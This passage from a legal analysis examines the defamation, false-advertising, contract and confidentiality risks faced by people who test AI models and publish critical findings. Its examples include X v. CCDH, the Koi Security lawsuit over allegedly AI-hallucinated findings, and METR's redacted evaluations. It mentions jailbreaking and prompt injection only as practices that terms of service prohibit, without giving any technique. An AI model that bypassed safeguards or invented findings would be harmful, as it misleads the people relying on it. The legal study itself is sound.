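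The trial judge found that the sound had moved along the wall between the two speakers, not around the room. The engineer responsible for the wording testified that "about the room" meant along the wall. The judge thought the engineer too intelligent to believe that and concluded that he had known the sentence was false when the magazine published it. The court awarded Bose $115,296, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Libel decision affirms freedom of press*.

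An appeals court reversed the award, and in 1984 the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. It held that appeals judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves, even though they normally defer to a trial judge's view of the witnesses. The Court accepted that the engineer's explanation was not credible, but said this did not prove he had lied in 1970. He might have chosen the wrong words and later refused to admit the mistake in court. The listeners had heard something odd and hard to describe, and the published phrase was one reasonable attempt to put it into words. The Court left open whether the Constitution requires actual malice in every product disparagement case.

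AI evaluators often have to describe behaviour that is just as awkward to put into words. Suppose a model working as an agent runs a command that lists files outside its assigned folder, and the evaluator writes that it "tried to escape". The phrase suggests a purpose that the log doesn't show. Under *Bose*, a prominent developer would struggle to prove actual malice if the evaluator honestly thought the phrase fitted. The ruling does not make the phrase accurate, though, and Consumers Union had to defend itself for 13 years. It is much cheaper to print the command and say what it did. (Consumers Union had a quicker win when Sharper Image sued over a review of its air purifier, thanks to California's anti-SLAPP law.)

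### Disputed scientific conclusions

Developers will often accept an evaluator's data but dispute the conclusion. Two federal appeals courts have made lawsuits on that basis very hard to win.

*ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013) concerned two competing drugs that help premature babies breathe. Chiesi, which made one of them, paid for a study of hospital records. The resulting journal article reported that babies who received ONY's drug were 49.6% more likely to die than babies who received Chiesi's. ONY sued Chiesi, its US marketing partner Cornerstone, the authors and the journal's publishers, claiming false advertising, injurious falsehood (the broader tort that includes trade libel) and interference. ONY alleged that the authors had left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital, which would have shown that the two groups were not comparable.

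The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld the dismissal of these claims. It reasoned that conclusions about unsettled scientific questions are closer to opinion than to fact, and that other scientists can judge them better than juries can. The authors had described their data and method accurately and disclosed their funding. The court also protected Cornerstone's use of the article in its marketing, as long as the company did not misrepresent the article's conclusions.

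The only claim in *Pacira BioSciences v. American Society of Anesthesiologists* (2023) was trade libel. The society's journal had published a pooled analysis of earlier trials, a review and an editorial, all of which found that Pacira's painkiller Exparel worked no better than cheaper standard drugs. Pacira alleged that the authors had chosen studies selectively and used poor methods. The Third Circuit held that the conclusions were opinions that could not be proved false in court, though Pacira could dispute them in the scientific literature. The court relied partly on the fact that the authors had disclosed their data and its limits to specialists who could judge the conclusions for themselves.

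The same reasoning should help an evaluator who concludes from 200 disclosed tests that a chatbot's safeguards are weak, although both cases involved academic journals.

Neither ruling protects invented or misreported data. The paper in *ONY* could leave out an analysis that its critics wanted, but ONY had not claimed that anyone made up the hospital records. The Second Circuit pointed out that even expert readers cannot easily detect fabricated data. Readers of the nonprofit's report likewise could not tell if it had run its test five times and published the worst run as though it were the only one, or if it had tested downloaded weights while claiming to test the hosted chatbot.

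### False advertising and evaluators with something to sell

The Lanham Act, the main federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a business sue over false or misleading statements of fact in "commercial advertising or promotion", including statements about someone else's product. This claim is more dangerous than trade libel in one respect, because the plaintiff generally does not have to prove that the advertiser knew or suspected the statement was false. The plaintiff can also get an order stopping the statement without naming lost customers, but needs evidence of harm to recover damages. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the parties need not be direct competitors, provided the statement hurt the plaintiff's sales or business reputation.

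A nonprofit that sells nothing faces little risk under the Lanham Act, because its report is not advertising. The risk is much greater for a company that sells a safety filter and publishes tests in which other companies' models fail without it, or for a developer whose benchmark favours its own model. Courts usually consider whether the publication looks like an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker had an economic motive. Many AI testing firms also sell protective software, and they often publish their findings on the same website as their prices.

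*Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014) is close to that situation. CertiChem tested plastics for chemicals that mimic oestrogen, and its sister company PlastiPure sold know-how for making plastics without them. They published a journal article and then used its findings in sales material that criticised Eastman's plastic. A jury sided with Eastman, and the Fifth Circuit upheld an order against the marketing claims. The companies relied on *ONY*, but the court distinguished it because Eastman had sued over advertisements to customers, which lacked the context of a full scientific article. An evaluator may therefore be liable for a sales slide that quotes a paper even if the paper itself is protected.

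Security companies have similar disputes over how they label rivals' software. The anti-malware company Malwarebytes classified a competitor's products as "malicious" and a "threat". In *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the competitor's suit, which included Lanham Act and interference claims. An AI company that calls a rival's model "unsafe" could face the same argument, that customers in its market read the word as a technical finding.

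Secret funding makes the question harder. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington, DC, ruled on a suit by the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC against its American competitor Micron and a public affairs firm. YMTC alleged that Micron had secretly funded a website that posed as a policy project. One of the site's reports urged Apple to drop YMTC and buy from suppliers such as Micron. Apple suspended its plans to buy YMTC's chips, and YMTC estimated that it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

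The judge held that the report and an earlier blog post were political speech, because they were mostly about national security and called for government action. Tushnet (2026), in *anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech*, objects that almost any product can become a political topic and that a company could use a front group to spread false claims about a competitor. Tushnet contrasts the ruling with *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), in which an appeals court let a Lanham Act claim proceed against the publisher of a supplement guide that a supplement company allegedly controlled in secret.

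Under these rulings, a court could treat an AI report funded by a rival developer as either advertising or research. The evaluator would be safer using the report to ask regulators to act than to tell customers which model to buy. In both cases, the evaluator should disclose the funding to avoid being accused of hiding a sponsor, though the report could still count as advertising.

### Interference claims added to the complaint

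Companies that sue over a publication often add a claim for interference with a contract or with expected business. To prove interference with a contract, the developer must generally show that the evaluator knew about the contract and deliberately disrupted it, causing the developer to lose money. A claim for interference with expected business does not require a contract, but the evaluator must usually have done something independently wrongful, such as making a defamatory statement.

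The hypothetical nonprofit probably did not know that the hospital group was a customer, so a claim over that contract should fail. The developer would have a stronger claim if the nonprofit had emailed the hospital group and urged it to cancel. Even then, under the *Restatement*, giving someone truthful information is not improper interference.

These extra claims rarely succeed if the publication itself is lawful. The interference claim in *ONY* failed along with the others. Tushnet reported that in June 2026 a judge dismissed a complaint that combined defamation, interference, false advertising and trade libel claims over Instagram videos. The extra claims can also fail when the defamation claim survives. Christopher Hadnagy sued over a transparency report that the security conference Def Con published about him. In *Hadnagy v. Moss* (2024), the US District Court for the Western District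 of Washington let the defamation claims over the report and a later update continue, but dismissed the business disparagement and interference claims.

Plaintiffs still have reasons to include these claims. Defence lawyers must research and answer the elements of each one, and some have longer filing deadlines than defamation. A federal Lanham Act claim can also continue after the state claims end. Tushnet (2026), in *look, there's a lawsuit*, describes a suit against a comedian that combined all four kinds of claim. After the comedian filed an anti-SLAPP motion, the plaintiff dropped the state claims and continued with an amended federal one. The court awarded the comedian $39,560 in legal fees for the dropped claims.

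### MeetingTV v. Koi Security

A pending case shows how a single line in a technical report can hurt a business. On December 30, 2025, the Israeli-founded security company Koi Security published a report on browser extensions that it said had infected 8.8 million users, and attributed them to a Chinese group it named DarkSpectre. One campaign used 18 extensions to collect details of online meetings, and Koi's list of the campaign's domains included one belonging to MeetingTV, a US videoconferencing startup. Security companies use such lists to decide what to block. MeetingTV says that security vendors and internet providers then cut off its services around the world.

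MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says Koi did not contact him before publication and that he learned of the report only by asking security firms why they were blocking his sites, according to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*. Koi removed a MeetingTV domain on February 12, about six weeks after publication, and wrote that there was "no evidence" connecting it to the malicious infrastructure. By early June, only some vendors had lowered their warnings.

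MeetingTV sued Koi in federal court in Southern California on March 18, 2026. The case is docketed as libel and slander, and the complaint accuses Koi of publishing its findings negligently. MeetingTV wants a retraction and compensatory and punitive damages. *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* (Asokan, 2026) reports that MeetingTV also sued two of Koi's researchers and two executives personally. In May it added as a defendant Palo Alto Networks, the security company that had bought Koi in April for a reported $400 million.

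The alleged AI error concerns an extension called "Twitter X Video Downloader", which Koi described as the link between the meeting campaign and the rest of DarkSpectre. MeetingTV says the extension does not exist and suggests Koi's AI analysis tool, Wings, invented it. However, Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that an AI system produced the disputed findings. The list at the end of Koi Security's *DarkSpectre* includes a Firefox add-on with "xtwitterdownloader" in its identifier. That could be the same extension, though the name alone does not prove that it did what Koi described.

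Koi and Palo Alto argue that security research is protected speech and that the report never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker. But Koi called MeetingTV's recording service, Zoomcorder, both a legitimate service and the operation's "public-facing front", and many readers would take the second description as an accusation. Koi has a better argument on causation, which is that vendors may have blocked MeetingTV because of earlier complaints about the platform or a warning from another security firm, Proofpoint. If so, MeetingTV would have trouble proving how much of its loss came from Koi's report.

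The parties also disagree about Koi's motive. MeetingTV alleges that Koi published the report while negotiating its own sale, to show off Wings and get a higher price, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*. In its motion to dismiss, Palo Alto calls the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging", as quoted in Calcalist's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. The report ends by promoting Wings and inviting readers to book a demonstration, which makes it easier to portray as advertising. Press reports from the summer of 2026 did not mention a ruling on the motion.

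### Using AI to grade answers or write reports

Evaluators now routinely use one model to grade another's answers, because people cannot read tens of thousands of transcripts. An evaluator that publishes the results is as responsible for them as it would be for a human assistant's work. If the evaluator had no reason to suspect a grading error, the error is probably carelessness rather than actual malice.

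A total can also look reasonable when many of the individual grades are wrong. Suppose 70 of the chatbot's 200 answers were harmful. An AI grader flags 65 of them and 13 of the 130 harmless answers, for a total of 78. The reported failure rate is 39% instead of 35%, a difference few readers would care about. But if the nonprofit prints flagged answers as examples, one in six could be a false accusation.

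A person should therefore read every answer that the report will quote or describe, and all 78 flagged answers in a test this small. In a larger test, people can grade a random sample that includes answers the AI passed, and the evaluator can publish how often they disagreed with the AI. If a model drafted any of the text, someone should trace each statement about the developer back to a log entry or document, especially any explanation of why something happened, since a model can supply a plausible cause that nobody tested.

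The evaluator should also keep track of who reuses its results. Koi's correction did not automatically reach the companies that had copied its list. If buyers or public leaderboards import an evaluator's grades, the evaluator should tell them directly which grade was wrong, as well as correcting the original web page.

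## Breach of a model's terms of service

The terms of service of most large AI companies ban at least some of what red teamers do, so a developer can often prove that an evaluator broke them. Recovering money is much harder, because most of the harm from a negative report comes from how readers react to it rather than from the breach itself.

### The terms in late 2026

Anyone who opens an individual ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1. Claude users accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8. The company behind the Grok chatbot, formerly xAI, now contracts as SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on August 14, and it last updated its *Terms of Service* (2026) on October 27. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), for its image generator, took effect on May 27.

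Google and Meta each spread their rules over several documents. For Google, the table below uses the April 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which Google has since revised. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. For Meta, the table uses the April 2025 licence for the downloadable Llama 4 models.

| Company | Bypassing safeguards | Automated querying | Competing uses | Where disputes go |
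|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No automated extraction of data or output | No using output to develop competing models | Arbitration, with some claims in San Francisco courts |
| Anthropic | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" | Banned without an API key or permission | No developing competing products or services | San Francisco courts |
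| Google | No attempts to bypass safety features | Allowed through the API | No developing competing models | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Meta | No circumventing safety measures | No limit on the user's own machines | Allowed, but a model trained on Llama's output must carry its name | California courts |
| SpaceXSI | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | No bots or unauthorised automated access | No developing competing models, products or services | Courts in Tarrant or Wichita County, Texas |
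| Midjourney | No general ban | No automated tools | No "developing or offering competitive products or services" | Arbitration in Santa Clara County |

Meta has separate terms for its Meta AI assistant. Somantix Ledger (2026), a newsletter that tracks changes to such terms, reported in May that Meta had cut the list of banned uses from 14 to eight.

How these clauses affect the hypothetical nonprofit depends on how it tested the chatbot. If it asked for something harmful in plain words and the chatbot complied, it can argue that it bypassed no safeguards, but it can't argue this about jailbreak prompts. Even a plain request can break a separate rule on content. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), for example, bans generating material that facilitates self-harm or illegal activities, and evaluators request such material in many safety tests. SpaceXSI exempts its official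 red team and anyone with its written consent, and some other developers waive parts of their terms for approved research.

An evaluator who sends prompts by script should generally use an API account. Anthropic, for example, bans bots on consumer accounts but exempts access with an API key. API customers still face other restrictions. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, which covers API customers, bans bypassing safeguards.

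The bans on competing uses matter most to firms that sell something. A testing company that trains a safety filter on a chatbot's answers might be building a competing product under Anthropic's terms, which cover products and services as well as models. Only grading the answers should not count as competing. Midjourney's rules used to be stricter. An earlier version, reproduced in TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a history of the Midjourney Terms of Service?*, barred "competitive research", which could have covered a comparison of several image generators.

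Anthropic's terms also bar use that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the clause could cover a test whose results embarrass the company. A court might well read it more narrowly, since it regulates how people use the service and does not mention reviews.

### Bans on publishing benchmarks

Software companies have tried to control published test results since the 1980s, when the computer scientist David DeWitt published benchmarks in which Oracle's database performed poorly. Oracle began forbidding customers to publish benchmarks without permission, and lawyers still call such terms DeWitt clauses. The consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney do not contain one.

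Google Cloud's *Service Terms* contain a milder version. A customer may publish benchmark results only if it includes everything needed to repeat the tests and lets Google test the customer's own public products and publish those results. The second condition doesn't affect a nonprofit with no products. The first is difficult for safety testers, who often withhold their most dangerous prompts. An evaluator that publishes only categories and harmless examples may breach the clause, even if withholding the rest was responsible. The terms also prohibit customers from letting a third party run the tests, so borrowing a friendly company's account is risky.

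Some unreleased products have stricter rules. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers from disclosing a preview product's output to third parties without written permission, which would rule out publishing even one harmful answer. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through its main AI platform. An evaluator should check the list on the day of testing and save a copy.

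### Suspended accounts and the Midjourney bans

A developer can suspend an account without going to court, so suspension is a much more likely response than a lawsuit. OpenAI may suspend users who break its terms or whose use could cause "risk or harm" to the company or anyone else, and it offers an appeal. Anthropic may suspend users without notice if it believes they have broken its terms. SpaceXSI reserves the right to suspend users for no reason where the law allows, and Midjourney may ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason".

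Companies do not enforce these rules evenly. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that xAI promised to suspend people who used Grok to make illegal images, but little happened while users generated at least 20,000 of them. An evaluator cannot rely on such leniency, because OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all state that failing to enforce a rule does not waive the right to enforce it later.

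In late 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills, sometimes from prompts that did not name a film, and posted the results online. Midjourney banned him without refunding his subscription. He opened another account and published more examples, and Midjourney banned him again. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the tests and the bans in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published by IEEE Spectrum in January 2024.

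Midjourney also changed its terms shortly before Christmas 2023 to forbid using the service to try to violate other people's intellectual property rights. Users who did so could face legal action or a permanent ban. According to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, the company had previously threatened legal action only if the infringement cost it money. Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement* reported a heavy backlash to the ban and the new terms.

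Midjourney's May 2026 terms still contain the clause. A tester who types "popular movie screencap" to see what comes out can say that they were not trying to copy anything, which is harder to say after asking for a particular scene from a particular film. The distinction may matter in a lawsuit, but it would not prevent a ban, because Midjourney can ban users without a reason. The terms also allow only one account per person, so opening a second one to continue the tests is itself a breach.

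### Proving the contract and the breach

California law governs the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney. To win a breach of contract claim under that law, the developer has to prove that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the evaluator broke the contract and that the breach caused harm.

Clicking "I agree" at sign-up normally creates a contract. Users are more likely to avoid being bound by terms that they could only have found through an inconspicuous link, or that changed after they joined. KQED reported on a 2026 dispute in which people suing xAI denied having agreed to its terms. Their lawyers said the company had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen. One plaintiff had opened an account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future revisions. An evaluator that opened an account recently and saved a copy of the terms would struggle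 to make the same argument.

Terms may also apply only to people using an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit a company from collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram while logged out. An analyst who studies transcripts posted by others is in a similar position because the analyst has not accepted the developer's terms.

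Evaluators often publish the evidence of their own breach. A published log of 200 prompts is excellent protection against a defamation claim, but if half of the prompts are jailbreaks, it also proves that the evaluator tried to bypass the model's safeguards. Leaving out the log would weaken the report and do little to hide the breach, since the developer can usually find the prompts in its own records.

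### Why a truthful report is a poor basis for contract damages

Contract damages are supposed to put the developer where it would have been if the evaluator had kept the contract. If the evaluator generated 200 answers, they probably cost the developer a few dollars at most. The developer could also claim the staff time it spent investigating the account, but the large losses come later, for example when a hospital group reads the report and cancels a $600,000 order.

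The developer can correctly argue that without the nonprofit's breach there would have been no report, and the hospital would not have cancelled. To recover the loss, it must also show that the loss was reasonably foreseeable when the parties made the contract, and prove the amount with reasonable certainty. A company that sells a $20 subscription would have trouble showing that the customer took on the risk of causing it to lose a hospital contract. If the report is accurate, the chatbot's behavior was also a cause of the cancellation.

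The First Amendment is a further obstacle. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising not to, and the source lost his job. The Supreme Court allowed him to sue over the broken promise, so the press has no general right to ignore its agreements. But the Court noted that he was seeking compensation for his lost job and reduced earning capacity, not for damage to his reputation.

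*Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999) applied that distinction to an undercover investigation. Television reporters used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and filmed unsafe food handling. Food Lion did not sue for defamation, but the federal appeals court held that it still had to meet defamation law's standard of fault to recover for the effects of the broadcast. The company was left with $2 in damages, $1 for trespass and $1 for the reporters' disloyalty as employees.

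A developer can claim more in damages if it can identify costs it would have had even if the findings had not been published. In a 2022 case over secret recordings at Planned Parenthood, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld damages for the cost of investigating the infiltration and improving security. An AI developer might similarly claim the cost of tracing a tester's accounts. It would have a weaker claim for the cost of fixing the flaw, since the flaw existed before the test.

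Some contracts are written so that the company need not prove loss. Anthropic's users agree that a breach of its usage rules causes "irreparable harm" and that the company can get a court order without proving actual damage. Courts do not always accept such promises, and an order to stop using Claude would be much easier to get than an order to take down a report. Users of Anthropic and SpaceXSI also promise to cover the company's losses and legal fees arising from a breach. A court could read these clauses as applying only to claims by third parties, a limit that OpenAI and Midjourney state expressly in their equivalent clauses.

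People who use Grok inside the social network X are under X's terms instead, which set penalties in advance for bulk data collection. The November 2024 version charged $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day in breach of the terms. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reported that the scraping penalties remained in the version effective January 15, 2026, and that the Knight First Amendment Institute had said the terms "will stifle independent research". A tester asking Grok 200 questions would fall far below the threshold, but someone studying the chatbot's public replies across X might reach it.

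The forum clause also affects the cost of a defence. OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, so an evaluator should decide whether to do so before testing. Midjourney makes each side pay its own lawyers, whoever wins. SpaceXSI sends disputes about its service, including tort claims, to Texas. If a court refuses to enforce that clause, the parties must go to arbitration and keep its existence secret.

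### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The best-known attempt to recover contract damages for a critical report is X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that received the July 2023 demand letter. CCDH had published two damaging reports that year. In February it estimated that X could earn up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue from ten accounts X had banned and later restored. In June it said that 99 of the 100 hateful posts it had reported from paying subscribers were still up four days later.

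X claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping, or using software to collect posts automatically, for the February report. It did not sue for defamation. X also alleged that CCDH had used someone else's login to search X data held by Brandwatch, a social media analysis company. On that basis, X brought a claim under the CFAA, the federal computer-misuse law, and two claims that CCDH had caused Brandwatch to break its contract with X. X said that advertisers had paused their spending because of the reports and that it had lost at least tens of millions of dollars.

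The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief that the institute and three civil liberties groups filed in support of CCDH. They argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to collect damages for reputational harm caused by criticism.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case on March 25, 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports, but Breyer concluded that it could not get that without proving defamation. At a hearing the month before, he had ridiculed the idea that CCDH could have foreseen such losses when it accepted the terms in 2019, years before X brought back the banned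 accounts.

The computer-access claim failed because the CFAA covers technological harm, such as the cost of repairing a damaged system, and X had not alleged a loss of that kind. CCDH had not changed or deleted any data, and the servers belonged to Brandwatch. Breyer also rejected the two claims about Brandwatch's contract.

X asked to rewrite its contract claim around the cost of protecting its platform from scraping. Breyer refused, partly because he suspected that X wanted to make CCDH spend more on its defence. An evaluator would find it harder to defend against a developer that sought anti-scraping costs from the start and did not claim for lost advertising.

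X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending at the end of 2025. Breyer's decision does not bind other judges, and an evaluator should check the status of the appeal before relying on the decision. The case also gave X a reason to prefer another court, and X's later terms moved disputes to Texas. CCDH left the platform in November 2024, before the change took effect.

### Laws against gag clauses

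A contract term that directly forbids customers to publish criticism may be void. Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act in 2016, after businesses had used their standard contracts to fine customers for bad reviews. The Act voids terms in standard contracts that restrict reviews, penalise people for them or take over the copyright in them. Besides ordinary reviews, it covers a "performance assessment" of a product or service, and a table of a chatbot's failure rates fits that description well.

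The protection has several gaps for evaluators:

- The Act protects an "individual" who is party to the contract. A researcher with a personal subscription should qualify, but a nonprofit that signed up in its own name may not.
- The contract must be a standard form used in selling or leasing goods or services, with no real chance to negotiate. It is unclear whether a free account counts. Contracts with employees and independent contractors do not, which excludes many paid testers.
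- The Act leaves defamation law and legal duties of confidentiality in place, and companies can still protect trade secrets.
- It protects the publication of an assessment but does not give anyone permission to use a bot or a jailbreak prompt to produce it.

Only the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities can sue under the Act. An evaluator can still raise the Act as a defence, because a clause it forbids is void from the start. If Anthropic tried to use its clause on reputational harms against an individual subscriber's review, the subscriber could argue that the Act voids the clause to that extent. The same argument could be made against Google Cloud's conditions on benchmarks, though many of its customers are companies. The Act is less useful against a suspension under a clause that lets the company close any account, since that clause does not mention reviews.

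California has a similar law that consumers can enforce themselves. It bars sellers from using consumer contracts to waive a consumer's right to comment on the seller or its products, with a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for a first violation.

New York challenged a benchmark ban long before either law existed. Network Associates sold the McAfee antivirus programs under terms that barred customers from publishing benchmark results or reviews without its consent. When the magazine *Network World* published an unfavourable review of the company's firewall in 1999, Network Associates cited the ban and demanded a retraction. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued in 2002, and in 2003 a trial judge ordered the company to stop using the wording.

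The New York ruling is narrow. Network Associates had introduced the restriction with a reference to "rules and regulations", and the judge found that customers might think a government had imposed it. That objection does not apply to a company that presents its benchmark clause honestly as a contract term, as Google Cloud does. A state could still argue that the clause harms the public by keeping product flaws secret, but the decision gives that argument only limited support.

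### When copyright law displaces the contract

Developers may also object that an evaluator copied and published the model's answers. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act can block such a claim. It overrides state-law claims to rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of material copyright covers, but courts disagree about how often contract claims fall into that category.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the licence forbade commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that copyright applies against everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agree to it.

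The Second Circuit ruled against the lyrics website Genius in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius had hidden the words "red handed" in its transcriptions in Morse code, by alternating straight and curly apostrophes, and then found the same pattern in Google's search results. It sued Google for breaking its terms of service, but songwriters and publishers owned the lyrics. The court held that copyright law displaced the contract claim because the claim was really an attempt to stop copying.

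In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X sued a company that scraped and sold public posts. California judge William Alsup held that X, which does not own what its users write, could not use its terms to create a private copyright system in which it decided who could copy those posts and at what price.

An AI developer suing over published answers would face a similar difficulty. OpenAI assigns users whatever rights it has in a chatbot's output. Anthropic does the same for users who comply with its terms, so a tester who broke them may not get those rights. That may make little difference, because current US law gives no copyright to text that a model wrote without enough human creativity. A court following *ML Genius* or *Bright Data* could decide that the developer is using a contract to claim control over copying that copyright law denies it. A court following *ProCD* could enforce the contract.

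Copyright law is much less likely to preempt the rules that evaluators break most often, which are bans on jailbreak prompts and bots. These bans regulate how someone uses the developer's service, whether or not they copy the answers. An evaluator might therefore defeat a claim over the 78 answers it published and still face one over the prompts that produced them.

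## Confidentiality duties of evaluators with inside access

An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement to study an unreleased model or internal data usually gets permission to run tests that would break an ordinary user contract. But the agreement also governs what the evaluator may say afterwards, which gives the developer a much stronger legal claim against publication. Publishing even a true finding can breach it.

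Evaluators have few standard terms to rely on. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, negotiate its agreements with four developers, but a small nonprofit with no lawyer will more likely end up with the developer's standard agreement.

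### Clauses to check before signing

The definition of confidential information matters most. Many agreements cover all non-public information the developer shares, and some also cover the evaluator's own results. If the hypothetical nonprofit agreed to include its own results, it would owe the developer a duty to keep the 39% figure confidential from the moment it calculated it. A safer definition excludes anything the evaluator already knew, worked out independently or could get from a public source.

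A review clause lets the developer read the report before publication. In a mild version, the developer gets 30 days to point out confidential details, and the evaluator may publish if the developer doesn't respond. In a strict version, the evaluator needs written approval, so the developer can block the report by not replying. Skipping the review is a breach even if the report contains no confidential information.

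A redaction clause lets the developer remove passages from the evaluator's report, and cuts to the evidence can weaken the evaluator's defence against a defamation claim. The evaluator should insist on the right to mark every cut and to say whether its conclusions depend on the missing material.

A non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism that is true and reveals nothing confidential. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, signed one when she left the company. In March 2025, days after her memoir about Facebook came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. Her publisher had not signed the agreement and kept selling the book. Evaluators should not accept such a clause, because publishing negative findings could breach it.

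Indemnity clauses make the evaluator pay for losses the developer suffers. If someone stole an unreleased model from a nonprofit evaluator's laptop, the nonprofit could owe far more than it owns, so it needs a cap on liability and probably insurance.

Termination clauses often let the developer end access at any time, including during a test that is going badly. The duty of secrecy usually continues afterwards, and the evaluator may have to return or destroy its files, including the logs it would need to defend its figures in court. One solution is for the evaluator's lawyer to keep a sealed copy.

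### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings.

METR had been working at Anthropic since August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

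Under the publication terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In its October announcement, Anthropic had given two reasons for keeping information private: it might help malicious actors, or it was commercially sensitive. As METR describes the redaction right, Anthropic did not have to show that either reason applied.

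METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

The terms did allow criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The February report had also counted a missing answer in a staff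 survey as a "no".

Outsiders cannot check conclusions when the evidence is missing. On November 27, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to hand over the full report, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

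### Stricter terms at OpenAI and in earlier projects

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR could use the model and read its unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential details, not approve METR's conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusion as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

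An informal understanding depends on the developer's goodwill. Many contracts state that the written text is the whole agreement, so a developer facing a much more damaging report could enforce its written rights.

METR also tried other terms in a pilot early in 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report*, in which four companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. As late as October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to older Anthropic terms that included a veto.

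| METR project | Main access | Developer's power over the report | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Non-public information from each company | Withdraw partway, or redact or anonymise its own information | Which redactions METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model and its unedited reasoning | Approve the report and block conclusions based on non-public information | That OpenAI had these rights and METR had changed no conclusions |
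| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
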